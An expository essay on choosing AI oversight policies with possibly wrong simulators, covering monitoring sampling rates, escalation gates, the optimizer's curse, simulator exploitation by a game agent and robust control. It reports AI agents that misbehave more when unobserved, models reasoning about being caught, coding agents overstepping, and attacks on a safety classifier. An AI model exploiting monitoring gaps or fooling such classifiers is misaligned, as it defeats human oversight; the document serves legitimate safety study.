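# Choosing AI oversight policies by planning in a simulator that may be wrong

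## What it means to choose an oversight policy in a simulator

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight of an AI system as deliberately monitoring the system and intervening in what it does, and they judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The overseer can be a person, a team, or a program. Programs are included because AI systems now take far more actions than people can read, and companies put a second AI model between the first one and the human reviewers.

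Even so, checking everything closely takes too many resources. An oversight policy is the rule for what to check, how often, and when to intervene. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes the policy that the AI company Anthropic applies to its own staff's use of its models. Anthropic runs monitoring models on every extended-thinking output from common agent scaffolds (the software that lets a model use tools over many steps). It also runs them on a quarter of the impactful tool calls from coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic with signs of tool use, and roughly 0.02% of the rest. A further stage filters out false alarms, and about 50 cases a week reach human researchers. The choice of these percentages matters, since the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating of misalignment risk all happened in the traffic monitored at the 0.2% rate.

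An overseer could pick such numbers by trying them out in use, but that is slow, and the failures are real ones. The alternative is to try them in a simulator, meaning any model that predicts how the overseen system will behave, from a one-line formula to a full replay of past use. Planning is the search for the policy that scores best there. Write $V_M(g)$ for the expected value of oversight policy $g$ in simulator $M$, counting harm prevented and subtracting the cost of checking. The planner adopts

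$$\hat g = \arg\max_g V_M(g).$$

The overseer gets $V(\hat g)$, the value of the chosen policy in reality. Regret is the shortfall from the best policy available, $\max_g V(g) - V(\hat g)$. A simulator is misspecified when its numbers, its structure, or its model of how the overseen system responds to oversight differs from reality. All simulators are misspecified to some degree, so we need to know how much regret a given error produces. That depends a great deal on whether the overseen system behaves the same under every policy or adjusts to the one it faces.

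### A published formula for the cost of oversight

In *The Stochastic Gap*, Pal and Bhattacharya (2026) build a simulator from a public log of purchasing at a multinational company, with 251,734 cases and about 1.6 million recorded events. It is a Markov model, in which the chances of each next step depend only on the current state. A state combines the latest activity with the type of item, an invoice-checking flag, a value band, and whether a person or a program acted. This gives 668 states, few enough to write the whole model down.

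The oversight policy in this model is a gate, $G(s)$, which equals 1 if a decision in state $s$ goes to a human and 0 if the AI agent decides alone. The gate escalates when the log holds too few earlier examples of the state, when the possible next steps are too evenly spread for a confident guess, or when too much money is at stake. The expected cost per case is

$$C(\pi;G) = \sum_s D_\pi(s)\,\big[\,c_H\,G(s) + c_A\,(1-G(s))\,\big].$$

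Here $\pi$ is the agent's own way of acting, and $D_\pi(s)$ is the expected number of times a case passes through state $s$. An autonomous decision costs $c_A$ and an escalated one costs $c_H$, which is higher. So the company pays the lower price for each decision that the agent takes alone and the higher one for each that a human handles. To bring in missed errors, Pal and Bhattacharya add a penalty $\lambda$ for every wrong decision that the gate lets through:

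$$C_\lambda(\pi;G) = C(\pi;G) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(1-G(s_t))(1-C_t)\Big],$$

where $T$ is the number of decisions in a case, and $C_t$ is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. Planning then means setting the gate's thresholds so that $C_\lambda$ is as small as possible.

Pal and Bhattacharya measure the trade-off between human interventions and safe completion. Their simulated agent always takes the most common next step, which counts as correct when it matches the step in the record. Loosening the limit on uncertainty from 1.5 to 2.25 bits cuts human interventions from 3.02 to 1.90 per case, but it also lowers the share of cases that finish safely from 55.6% to 45.2%. They do not recommend a limit. The better choice depends on how bad a failure is, which the log does not record.

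### One review decision, worked through

Reduce the formula to a single kind of action. A review costs 1 and always catches harm, a missed harmful action costs 200, and a fraction $p$ of actions is harmful. If the overseer reviews a fraction $q$ of actions at random, the expected cost per action is

$$q + (1-q)\,200p = 200p + q\,(1 - 200p).$$

This is linear in $q$, so the policy that minimizes it is at one end of the range. The overseer should review nothing if the harm rate is below 0.5% and everything if it is above.

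Now suppose the simulator's rate is 0.4%. Expected harm is then 0.8 per action, less than the review cost of 1, so the planner reviews nothing. If the true rate is 0.6%, expected harm is 1.2 per action and the best policy is to review everything. The planner has chosen the opposite policy, but the regret is only 0.2 per action.

The loss is small partly because both rates are close to the break-even point. If the true rate were 2%, the loss would be 3 per action. But the main reason is that the AI does not respond to the policy. 0.6% of its actions are harmful whether or not anyone checks, so the damage stays in proportion to the error in the estimate. If the AI's rate rose to 5% when it learned that nobody was checking, the same decision would lead to a loss of 9 per action.

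An error of this size is ordinary. The ratio of 0.6 to 0.4 is 1.5, which is also the median error in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). OpenAI forecast how often new models would misbehave by having them respond to old conversations.

An overseer who distrusts the single figure can plan over an uncertainty set, which is the range of models that might be true. The robust policy is the one whose worst result over that range is best. With rates from 0.4% to 0.6%, the loss per action is at most 1.2 for reviewing nothing and always 1 for reviewing everything, so the robust policy is to review everything. If the simulator was right, this policy adds 0.2 to the loss per action, the same amount it prevents if the rate is 0.6%.

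Reviewing actions to learn the harm rate is more worthwhile when many actions are still to come. Reviewing 10,000 randomly chosen actions would find about 40 harmful ones at the lower rate and about 60 at the higher one, with a standard deviation of six to eight, which is usually enough to tell the two rates apart. If the simulator was right, those reviews waste 2,000 in total, whereas a wrong policy loses 200,000 over a million actions. A planner who trusts the 0.4% and reviews nothing doesn't get this evidence and may stay wrong for a long time.

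### Wrong numbers, wrong structure, wrong response

In the review example, the model has the right structure but the wrong rate. Pal and Bhattacharya's model has errors of this sort too. With the limit at 2 bits, it predicted that the agent would be correct in 67.5% of the decisions it made alone, but on later cases held out from fitting, the agent was correct in 63.7%. Such a difference between simulation and use is called a sim-to-real gap, though "use" here was a replay of records. Larger and more recent samples usually narrow the gap.

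More data of the same kind will not fix a model whose structure is wrong. To predict how many cases finish safely, Pal and Bhattacharya multiply the chances of success at each step, which assumes that success at one step is independent of success at the next. In reality, cases on the routine path tend to stay on it, so successes cluster. At 2 bits, the model predicted that 40.4% of cases would finish safely, but 49.6% did.

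Even an error on the cautious side can change which policy looks best. Suppose a failed case is as bad as ten human interventions, and compare the three limits for which Pal and Bhattacharya publish full results: 1.5, 2 and 2.25 bits. The strictest limit is best under the predicted completion rates, but the 2-bit limit is best under the rates the agent achieved, by the equivalent of 0.16 interventions per case. As before, the regret is small and the agent does not respond to the gate.

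A modeller who fixes a structural error by adding detail has less data behind each number. When Pal and Bhattacharya went from 42 coarse states to 668 fine ones, the share of recorded steps with fewer than a thousand precedents rose from 3% to 12.5%.

The remaining kind of error is a wrong account of how the AI responds to oversight. In the cost formula, $D_\pi(s)$ does not depend on $G$, so the formula assumes that the agent visits the same states and makes the same mistakes whether the gate stops everything or nothing. This assumption is true by construction for an agent that copies the most common next step. It is false for an agent that chooses whatever behaviour serves it best given the oversight policy it expects (a best response), and the overseer cannot tell from a log of the old policy how far off it is. The concern applies to AI models as well as to people who cheat, since OpenAI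 notes that models under test sometimes reason about whether anyone will catch them misbehaving. For such agents, the overseer needs audit rules that account for the response from the start.

### The optimizer's curse

Even if the simulator's scores are noisy but have no systematic bias, a planner who takes the best score at face value will be disappointed on average. Each policy's score is its true value plus an error. The errors average zero over all the policies, but the policy with the top score is more likely than the others to have an error that raised its score. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

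If $n$ policies are equally good and their scores have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the winner's expected overestimate is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. This is 0.85 for three policies, about 1.5 for ten, and about 2.5 for a hundred. Comparing more policies therefore makes the winner's score more misleading, even if the simulator stays the same.

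In this example the regret is zero because all the policies are equally good. The harm comes from believing the score, for instance by cutting other safeguards because of it. When the policies differ, the highest-scoring policy is more often the best one, and the overestimate shrinks. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reports an overestimate of 0.54 for three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, with a 73% chance of picking the best. At two standard deviations apart, the overestimate is 0.21 and the chance is 92%. The original article gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a mistake in its simulation.

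Policies scored in the same simulator also share some of their errors. If every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the overestimate is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, so a correlation of 0.75 halves it. The shared error does not affect the ranking, but it can make every score too high or too low.

Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy moves each score towards the value expected before the simulation, and moves noisier scores further. If the true values of policies vary about as much as the noise does, each score should move halfway to that expected value. When all the scores are equally noisy, this lowers the winner's score but doesn't change the ranking. When some are noisier than others, a policy that scored very well on a handful of records can fall below one that scored lower on thousands. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes estimating the winner's value from keeping regret low, and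 shows that the best correction depends on which of these the decision-maker cares about.

These corrections mostly treat the errors as noise. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show what happens when the model is also misspecified. They built an artificial version of a real problem, assigning refugees to cities so that more of them find work, and arranged it so that no assignment could beat a random one. The standard method, which uses the same fitted model to choose the assignment and to score it, reported gains of around 60%. A common defence is to choose with a model fitted to half the data and score with a model fitted to the other half. This removes the shared noise, but two models of the same family can share a bias, in which case the second repeats the errors that made the chosen assignment look good. Of the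 55 papers they surveyed from *Management Science*, which published Smith and Winkler's warning in 2006, 53 relied on model-based scoring.

A planner that searches enough may choose a policy that does better in the simulator but worse in reality, which is called model exploitation.

Where possible, Bastani and colleagues would score the policy without a model of outcomes. This is a form of off-policy evaluation, which uses records made under one policy to estimate how another would have done. The analyst keeps only the records in which the old policy made the decision the new one would have made, and weights each by the inverse of the old policy's probability of making that decision. This works only if the old decisions were random with known probabilities. Monitoring by random sampling meets that condition. At a 0.2% sampling rate, each harmful action found counts as 500. The weakness is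 that finding one more or one fewer changes the estimate by 500.

### What AI developers report doing

No AI developer has reported choosing its monitoring by building a simulator of its AI's behaviour, scoring many oversight policies in it and adopting the best one, but parts of this procedure are in use.

OpenAI has a deployment simulator, which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) use in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* to forecast rates of misbehaviour and look for new kinds. They suggest that the estimates can inform the decision to release a model. The company has also used the results to inform "mitigations and deployment decisions", but it does not describe using them to set a monitoring rule. It monitors its internal coding agents with a separate system. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, describes a model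 that reads the agents' sessions after they end and passes suspicious ones to people.

Anthropic compared two oversight policies for its coding agent, Claude Code, using staged tests instead of a simulator. Claude Code used to ask the user before risky steps, and users approved 97% of the requests. In the alternative, auto mode, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous) decides instead. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers were each shown one clearly dangerous command in the middle of a coding session. The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the classifier blocked 89% of the same ones. Anthropic made auto mode the default on most of its plans. Because the gap was so wide and there were only two policies to choose from, the optimizer's curse can explain very little of the difference.

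The choice among versions of the classifier was more exposed to selection bias. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes variants that saw more or less of the agent's transcript, compared partly on a set of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. The finished version missed 17% of them. With 52 cases, the standard error of that rate is about 5 percentage points. The best-scoring of ten equally good variants, if their errors were independent, would look about 8 points better than it was. The true effect is probably smaller, because the variants were tested on the same 52 actions and because Anthropic rejected the variant with the fewest misses, which had blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

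A fresh test set is the usual protection, and Anthropic later arranged one. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier and shared the attacks that got through. Anthropic strengthened the classifier against them, and Apollo then tested it again on attacks Anthropic had never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

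## A game agent trained inside its own learned simulator

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained an agent to play a video game by planning in a simulator. They learned the simulator from records of the game, searched in it for the best policy (here a rule for playing, not for oversight), and tested that policy in the real game. The game was Take Cover, a scenario in a research version of the shooting game Doom. Monsters at the far end of a room shoot fireballs, which the agent dodges by moving left or right. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and an average above 750 over 100 runs counts as solving the game. The game follows the same rules whatever the agent does, so this case belongs with those where the overseen system does not react to the policy.

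Ha and Schmidhuber got the records by having an agent play 10,000 games with random moves. They trained one neural network to compress each frame into 64 numbers. They trained another to predict the next frame's 64 numbers, and whether the agent would die, from the current 64 and the agent's action. This second network was the simulator, and it could run without the game because each prediction served as the input for the next. The policy was a linear rule with 1,088 parameters, which an evolutionary search adjusted to make the agent survive as long as possible in the simulator.

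In early experiments, the search found movements that stopped the simulated monsters from firing at all in some runs. When a fireball started to form, the agent could make it vanish with certain movements. These movements do not work in the real game. The simulator only approximated the game's rules and did not track the number of monsters correctly, and the search found errors that helped the agent survive. Random play had produced little data on the states that a skilled player reaches, so the simulator was least reliable there. The policy also took the simulator's internal memory as an input, which made it easier to find movements that pushed the simulator into a favourable state.

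More simulated runs would have reduced the noise behind the optimizer's curse, but the fireballs would still have vanished.

### Why a noisier simulator gave a better policy

The simulator assigns probabilities to many possible next frames and draws one at random. A setting called the temperature controls how much the draws vary. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a policy at each of five temperatures and ran each one 100 times in the real game. The table gives the average number of steps survived and the spread across runs.

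| Temperature | Score in the simulator | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

For comparison, an agent that moves at random survives 210 steps in the real game, and the best earlier entry on the public leaderboard averaged 820.

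At the two lowest temperatures, the policies scored nearly perfectly in the simulator but did no better than random play in the actual game. At a temperature of 0.10, the simulator almost always samples the most likely continuation, and it never switches to one in which a monster fires. No fireballs appear whatever the agent does, so almost any policy gets a near-perfect score, and the search can't use the scores to find better policies.

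Raising the temperature brings the fireballs back. It also makes the tricks unreliable, because each trick needs one particular reaction from the simulator, and random draws often produce a different one. Dodging works for many different fireball paths, so it now scores better than the tricks. At a temperature of 1.15, the simulator is harder than the game because fireballs move less predictably and the agent sometimes dies for no reason, so the policy scored higher in the game than in training. At 1.30, the simulator is so hard that the agent learns less, but its policy is steadier. An overseer who cares more about rare disasters than about the average might still prefer that policy.

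The simulator that predicted its policy's score best did not produce the best policy. At temperature 1.30 the prediction was only 21 steps off, compared with 174 at 1.15, but the policy from 1.15 survived 339 steps longer in the real game. The simulated scores were highest at the temperature with the worst real result, so Ha and Schmidhuber needed the real game to choose the temperature. Their 100 runs per setting were enough to distinguish 1.15 from 1.00, a gap of 224 steps with a standard error of about 75. An overseer could likewise search for policies in a simulator and then test a few finalists in real use, which would cause far fewer real failures than doing the whole search in real use.

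### Varying the simulator on purpose

Robotics engineers use a similar method called domain randomization. They train a robot's controller in many versions of a simulator, with different textures, friction, masses and delays, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes. A controller that has to work in all of them can't rely on one exact friction value. Too much variation can hurt, as it did at temperature 1.30. *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* (2025) reports that some variation in camera position helped a controller work on a real robot, but too much hindered it.

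Surveys differ on how much domain randomization can fix. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) says it reduces every kind of gap between simulation and reality. *World Models* (2026), a survey that shares its title with Ha and Schmidhuber's paper, is more doubtful about physics, because engineers vary the numbers inside a physics engine whose structure may itself be wrong. A newer version, automatic domain randomization, starts from measured values and widens or narrows each range according to how well the controller does at the range's edges, but it still varies only the parameters that the engineers chose.

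An overseer could vary the harm rate or the reviewers' error rate in the same way. Doing so would not have fixed the purchasing model's assumption that steps succeed independently. It also would not prepare the overseer for an AI that misbehaves more when nobody is checking, unless someone had thought to vary that response too.

### When a simulator reverses the ranking of two policies

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a precise definition of what happened to the game agent, and a proof that the possibility is almost always there. Let $J_T(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ when the world follows transition model $T$, which gives the probability of each next state after each action. Rewards $t$ steps ahead count $\gamma^t$ times as much as immediate ones, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1. A simulator $T'$ is exploitable with respect to reality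 $T$ if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi).$$

In other words, $\pi$ is better in reality, but $\pi'$ is better in the simulator. The purchasing model was exploitable in this sense because it ranked the strictest limit and the 2-bit limit in the wrong order.

The theorem is that any set of policies containing an open subset has a reversed pair, unless the two models rank all the policies alike or one model gives every policy the same score. A set contains an open subset if it includes some policy together with every policy that differs from it by small enough changes in the action probabilities. An overseer who can set each review rate anywhere within a range is choosing from such a set. Restricting the search to nearly optimal policies does not help, because the theorem holds for them too.

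The proof compares the gradients of a policy's simulated and real values. Each gradient is the direction in which small changes to the policy's action probabilities raise that value fastest. If the two gradients point in different directions, some small change raises the simulated value and lowers the real one. A small step in that direction and a small step against it then give two policies that the models rank in opposite orders. To avoid this, the gradients must point the same way at every policy in the open subset where neither is zero. The harder part is showing that the two models must then rank all policies alike. This part uses the fact that a policy's value is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities. For such functions, agreement on a small patch extends to the whole space.

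A small error in the simulator is enough to make a worse policy look better. Suppose, as before, that each review carries a penalty of 1 and each missed harmful action a penalty of 200, but that the overseer now sets separate review rates for file deletions and outgoing emails. The simulator predicts that 2% of deletions and 1% of emails are harmful, so reviewing one more deletion should gain 3 (2% of 200, minus 1) and reviewing one more email should gain 1. If 1.5% of emails are really harmful, reviewing an email gains 2. Reviewing one more deletion and two fewer emails would then produce a net loss of 1, although the simulator predicts a net gain of 1.

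Yet the regret in this example is zero. Both kinds of action are worth reviewing in the simulator and in reality, so the planner reviews everything, which is correct. If there is time for only some reviews, the planner starts with deletions, which is also correct. The theorem guarantees that a reversed pair exists, but the reversal may be tiny, and the planner need not choose the worse policy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* notes that small, rare reversals are unlikely to matter for safety. The result for nearly optimal policies is also less worrying than it sounds, because if every policy in the set is within some margin of the best one in reality, the regret from choosing the wrong one is at most that margin.

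The theorem doesn't cover an overseer who compares a few fixed policies. Their ranking can still be wrong, as it was for the purchasing model, but it can also stay correct despite any error in the transition model. In the paper's two-state example, one policy always earns the reward, one never does, and one earns it in only one of the states. These three policies rank in the same order under every transition model. Comparing a few very different policies is therefore safer than fine-tuning many similar ones.

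### How far ahead it is safe to plan

Since some reversal is nearly always possible, the useful question is how large it can be. Call a reversal larger than $\varepsilon$ if reality favours one policy by more than $\varepsilon$ and the simulator favours the other by more than $\varepsilon$. Let $\delta$ be the simulator's error per step, meaning the largest share of probability that it puts on the wrong next states after any action in any state. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no reversal larger than $\varepsilon$ exists as long as the planner's horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is at most

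$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

If $\varepsilon = 1$, the overseer tolerates reversals worth up to one step's full reward. The safe horizon $H$ is then 11 steps with an error of $\delta = 0.01$ and 101 steps with $\delta = 0.0001$. Planning about ten times as far requires a simulator a hundred times as accurate, because a longer horizon has more steps where an error can occur, and each error can affect more later steps.

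The formula comes from a bound on how far a policy's simulated value can be from its real one. With $h$ for the horizon, the difference is at most

$$B = h - \frac{h}{1+(h-1)\delta}.$$

A reversal larger than $\varepsilon$ can occur only if the simulator's error on at least one of the two policies exceeds $\varepsilon$, which is impossible if $B \le \varepsilon$. Setting $B = \varepsilon$ and solving for $h$ gives $H$.

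In the worst case, the simulator swaps the effects of two actions. Both earn 1 per step while the system runs, but one keeps it running and the other has a chance $\delta$ at each step of shutting it down for good. With $\delta = 0.01$ and a horizon of 11, the safe action is worth 11 and the risky one 10, so the planner loses 1 by choosing the risky one. With a horizon of 101, the safe action is worth 101 and the risky one only 50.5.

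The square-root relationship depends on keeping the tolerance fixed while the total reward grows. The tolerance here, one step's reward, is 9% of the maximum a policy can earn over 11 steps but only 1% over 101 steps. If the overseer instead tolerates reversals worth a tenth of the maximum, the same bound allows 12 steps at $\delta = 0.01$ and about 1,100 at $\delta = 0.0001$.

In practice $\delta$ is hard to know. It is the largest error over all states and actions, including those that never appear in the records, so good average accuracy does not show that it is small. If the simulator is completely wrong about a single state, $\delta$ is 1 and the safe horizon for $\varepsilon = 1$ is 2 steps. But the formula gives a worst-case guarantee, and actual reversals can be much smaller. The size of the errors matters less than whether they favour the wrong policy. *Imperfect World Models are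 Exploitable* includes two small examples with a horizon of 10. In one, $\delta$ was 0.81 and the largest reversal was 0.66, although the bound was 8.79. In the other, $\delta$ was lower, at 0.64, but the largest reversal was 4.35.

### Experiments with short simulated runs

Short simulated runs have worked well in several experiments. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) trained agents to control virtual robots, with a physics program standing in for reality. Their method, MBPO (model-based policy optimization), starts each simulated run from a state the agent reached in the physics program and continues it for only a few steps. Errors therefore have little time to build up within a run, even though the full task lasts 1,000 steps.

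For a one-legged hopping robot, training worked best when simulator runs grew from 1 step to 15 over the course of training, and single-step runs kept much of the benefit. Runs of 200 steps did worse, even though the simulator was still fairly accurate at that length, and runs of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning. When Janner and colleagues scored a trained policy for this robot in both the simulator and the physics program, the two scores were highly correlated. Across all the tasks, the simulator tended to underestimate the real score, whereas exploitation would produce overestimates. This test doesn't rule out reversals, because it compares two scores for the same policy rather than the rankings of different policies.

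Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, report a similar result for a planner that looks a few steps ahead in a learned simulator, takes the first action, and plans again from the resulting state. When it planned 15 steps ahead to swing a two-jointed pendulum upright, the predicted rewards were close to the actual ones. Spieler and Behnke think the short horizon and constant replanning explain this. They compared predicted and actual rewards on only this task, but in other tests a longer horizon sometimes made performance worse.

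Short runs do not protect against a simulator that is wrong from the first step. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2024) tested MBPO with single-step runs on 15 tasks from a different collection that uses the same physics program. On six of them the agent never became better than random, although the same learning algorithm did well without simulated data. A follow-up, *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2025), traced the failure partly to rewards. The simulator learned to predict rewards and movements together, but their scales were so different that it learned the rewards badly and predicted almost no reward. Like the Doom simulator at its lowest temperature, it gave the agent little to learn from. After Barkley and Fridovich-Keil corrected this and a second fault, in how the simulator predicted movement, MBPO beat the version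 without simulated data on five of seven tasks where MBPO had failed.

### Penalizing what the simulator does not know

A common defence against exploitation is to subtract a penalty from a policy's score wherever the simulator's predictions are uncertain. Researchers usually measure this uncertainty by training several networks on the same records and checking how much their predictions differ. The predictions tend to differ more where data is scarce, which is also where a planner is most likely to find policies that score well only because the simulator is wrong.

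In Spieler and Behnke's experiments, disagreement is a good warning sign, but penalizing it doesn't always help. On a task with a running dog robot, runs with more disagreement had much lower rewards, with rank correlations between −0.80 and −0.93 depending on the planner. But the penalty made little difference to most of their own planner's results. When they added the penalty to an existing planner, TD-MPC2, the average score on eight humanoid-robot tasks fell from 761 to 166. Nearly all of the drop came from one reaching task, where the score fell from 5,037 to 399.

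The penalty also misses errors that all the networks share. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil found that two MBPO variants with safeguards against uncertain predictions failed in the same way as the original until the researchers repaired the simulator. Even when the penalty works, a strong one will tend to keep the planner close to the current oversight policy, because a new policy can lead to situations that the current one rarely produces. The planner may therefore never find a much better policy.

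Repairing the simulator avoids that drawback. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes showing people pairs of simulated runs and asking which is more realistic, concentrating on situations where the simulator's predictions are least certain. The question has to be about realism because people asked which run solves a maze better may choose one in which the player walks through a wall. In tests on ten-by-ten mazes, 1,600 such comparisons raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 87.6% to 97.2%, though a program that knew the true rules made the comparisons in place of people. People may find simulated AI sessions harder to judge, since an unrealistic session may not contain an error as obvious as walking through a wall.

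## An optimal controller that a one per cent error makes unstable

In the review example, a planner who put the harm rate at 0.4% when it was really 0.6% lost only 0.2 per action. A small error can do much more damage, even when the overseen system does not react to the policy. Control engineers also use a model to find the controller that performs best in it, and their standard method, LQG, can produce one that fails completely when a single number in the model is off by slightly more than 1%. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) gives this example and shows that there is no amount of model error, however small, that every LQG controller will tolerate.

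### What the regulator does

A regulator keeps a system close to a target, as a thermostat does with a room. In the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) case, the system changes at a rate that is linear in its state, the penalty is quadratic in the deviations and the control effort, and the noise is Gaussian. The regulator cannot observe the state directly, so a filter estimates it from noisy measurements and past commands. A feedback rule then multiplies the estimate by fixed numbers, called gains, to get the next command. If the model is exact, no other controller has a lower average penalty.

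Doyle's system has two state variables:

$$\dot x_1 = x_1 + x_2 + w,\qquad \dot x_2 = x_2 + u + w,\qquad y = x_1 + v.$$

Here $u$ is the command, $y$ is the measurement, $w$ is a random disturbance of intensity $\sigma$, and $v$ is measurement noise of intensity 1. Without control, any deviation grows. The cost is the long-run average of $q(x_1+x_2)^2+u^2$, so a designer who chooses a larger $q$ cares more about deviations and less about effort. The best command is $-f$ times the sum of the two estimates. The filter corrects both estimates at a rate of $d$ times the gap between the actual measurement and the expected one. The gains are

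$$f = 2+\sqrt{4+q},\qquad d = 2+\sqrt{4+\sigma}.$$

Now suppose that the actuator, the motor or valve that carries out the commands, is $m$ times as strong as the model assumes. The filter still predicts the effect of each command as if $m$ were 1. Whether deviations die out depends on the roots of a polynomial, and they can die out only if all its coefficients are positive. The two coefficients that depend on $m$ are $d+f-4+2(m-1)df$ and $1+(1-m)df$, so stability requires

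$$1-\frac{d+f-4}{2df} \;<\; m \;<\; 1+\frac{1}{df}.$$

With $q=\sigma=60$, both gains are 10 and the limits are 0.92 and 1.01. Positive coefficients are necessary but not sufficient for stability. The full test, the Routh–Hurwitz criterion, raises the lower limit to about 0.93 and leaves the upper one at 1.01.

The upper limit is so tight because the last coefficient is a small difference between two large terms. With these gains, it is $101-100m$, which equals 1 when the model is right and falls to zero when $m$ is 1% higher. Larger values of $q$ or $\sigma$ increase $df$ and shrink the margin further. Smaller values don't help much. Even as both approach zero, the gains only fall to 4, and the system stays stable only if the actuator is less than 6.25% too strong.

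The failure depends on the filter. If the regulator could measure both variables exactly, the same feedback gain of 10 would keep the system stable for any $m$ above 0.2. Engineers already knew that regulators with exact measurements are guaranteed to tolerate any actuator strength from half the modelled value upwards. That guarantee no longer holds when the regulator has to estimate the state, even though the filter and the feedback rule are each optimal for their own task.

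The failure can also be slow. At $m=1.02$, a deviation doubles about every 16 time units, whereas without control it would more than double in one unit. A short trial could easily miss this growth, even though the long-run cost is unbounded.

What makes a small error so expensive is feedback. The commands change the state that the filter has to estimate next, so a wrong prediction of their effect carries over into later estimates and later commands. An overseer who reviews a fixed share of actions has no such loop. One who tightens monitoring after every alarm may have one, for instance if the AI retries blocked actions and the retries set off more alarms. The 1% figure would not carry over, since review rates have to stay between 0% and 100% and Doyle's system is unstable to begin with. (Doyle notes that thin margins also occur in systems that are stable without control, but gives no example.)

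Doyle advised designers to test the margins of each design. An overseer can do the same by changing one number in the simulator at a time and rescoring the chosen policy after each change.

### Adding noise in the right place

The Doom agent learned a better policy when its simulator was noisier, but in Doyle's example, designing for a noisier system makes the controller more fragile. With $q=60$, the system tolerates an actuator up to 2.4% stronger than modelled when $\sigma$ is 1, but only 1% stronger when $\sigma$ is 60. In their lecture slides *Robust Control, H∞, ν and Glover-McFarlane*, Bernharsson and Åström give a general reason not to treat model error as extra noise: noise cannot make a stable system unstable. An engineer who tests the controller in a simulator that includes noise but has the wrong actuator strength will therefore never see the instability, however many runs they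 do.

Noise can still help if the designer puts it where the model may be wrong. Doyle suggested computing the filter for fictitious noise, although the filter is then no longer optimal for the real noise. In the example, the disturbance enters both equations, but an actuator error enters only the second. If the designer computes the filter for noise of intensity 60 in the second equation alone, the safe range of $m$ widens to about 0.69 to 1.13. At an intensity of a million, the controller tolerates an actuator three times as strong as the model assumes. The filter then gives more weight to measurements and less to its predictions of the commands' effects, so it also reacts more to measurement noise.

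### Planning against a set of models

Robust control includes the possible errors in the planning problem. Hansen and Sargent (2001), in *Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory*, recount how control theorists found that policies designed for a supposedly correct model sometimes did much worse than they should have. From the mid-1970s, the theorists developed ways to design for a set of models close to the original one. In Doyle's example, this set might contain every $m$ from 0.9 to 1.1. A designer would accept only controllers that are stable for all of these values, and choose the one with the lowest worst-case cost. The LQG controller fails this stability test, but the version computed for noise of intensity 60 in the second equation passes.

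The purchasing model from the first section calls for a different technique, because its errors are in the probabilities of moving from one state to another. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, developed one for such problems. An ordinary planner uses the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, under the best available action. The robust planner uses the worst probabilities in the set:

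$$V(s)=\max_{a}\;\min_{p\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\;\sum_{s'}p(s')\,\big[\,r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\,\big].$$

Here $\mathcal P(s,a)$ contains the next-state distributions that might be true after action $a$ in state $s$, $r$ is the reward, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The planner starts with any guess for $V$, computes the right-hand side for every state, uses the results as the new $V$, and repeats until the values settle. The values always settle because each round multiplies the remaining error by at most $\gamma$. The robust policy takes the maximizing action in each state.

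The extra work is the minimization inside each step. In Iyengar's tests with 500 states, robust planning by this method took about twice as long as ordinary planning, and with 2,000 states it took nearly five times as long. That is manageable for the purchasing model, which has 668 states.

The equation relies on an assumption that Iyengar calls rectangularity, which means that the true distribution for one state and action puts no limit on the true distribution for another, or on what happens later. Iyengar illustrates how this can fail with an urn of 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the rest are blue or green in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball, reveals whether it is green, and later reveals its colour. If between 20 and 40 balls are blue, the chance of red is still one third in every case. But a planner who bets on red and uses the robust equation assumes the worst number of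 blue balls at each stage. With 20 blue balls, the chance that the ball is not green is 50/90. With 40 blue balls, the chance that a ball that is not green is red is 30/70. Multiplying the two gives 24%, which is too low because the same urn cannot hold both 20 and 40 blue balls.

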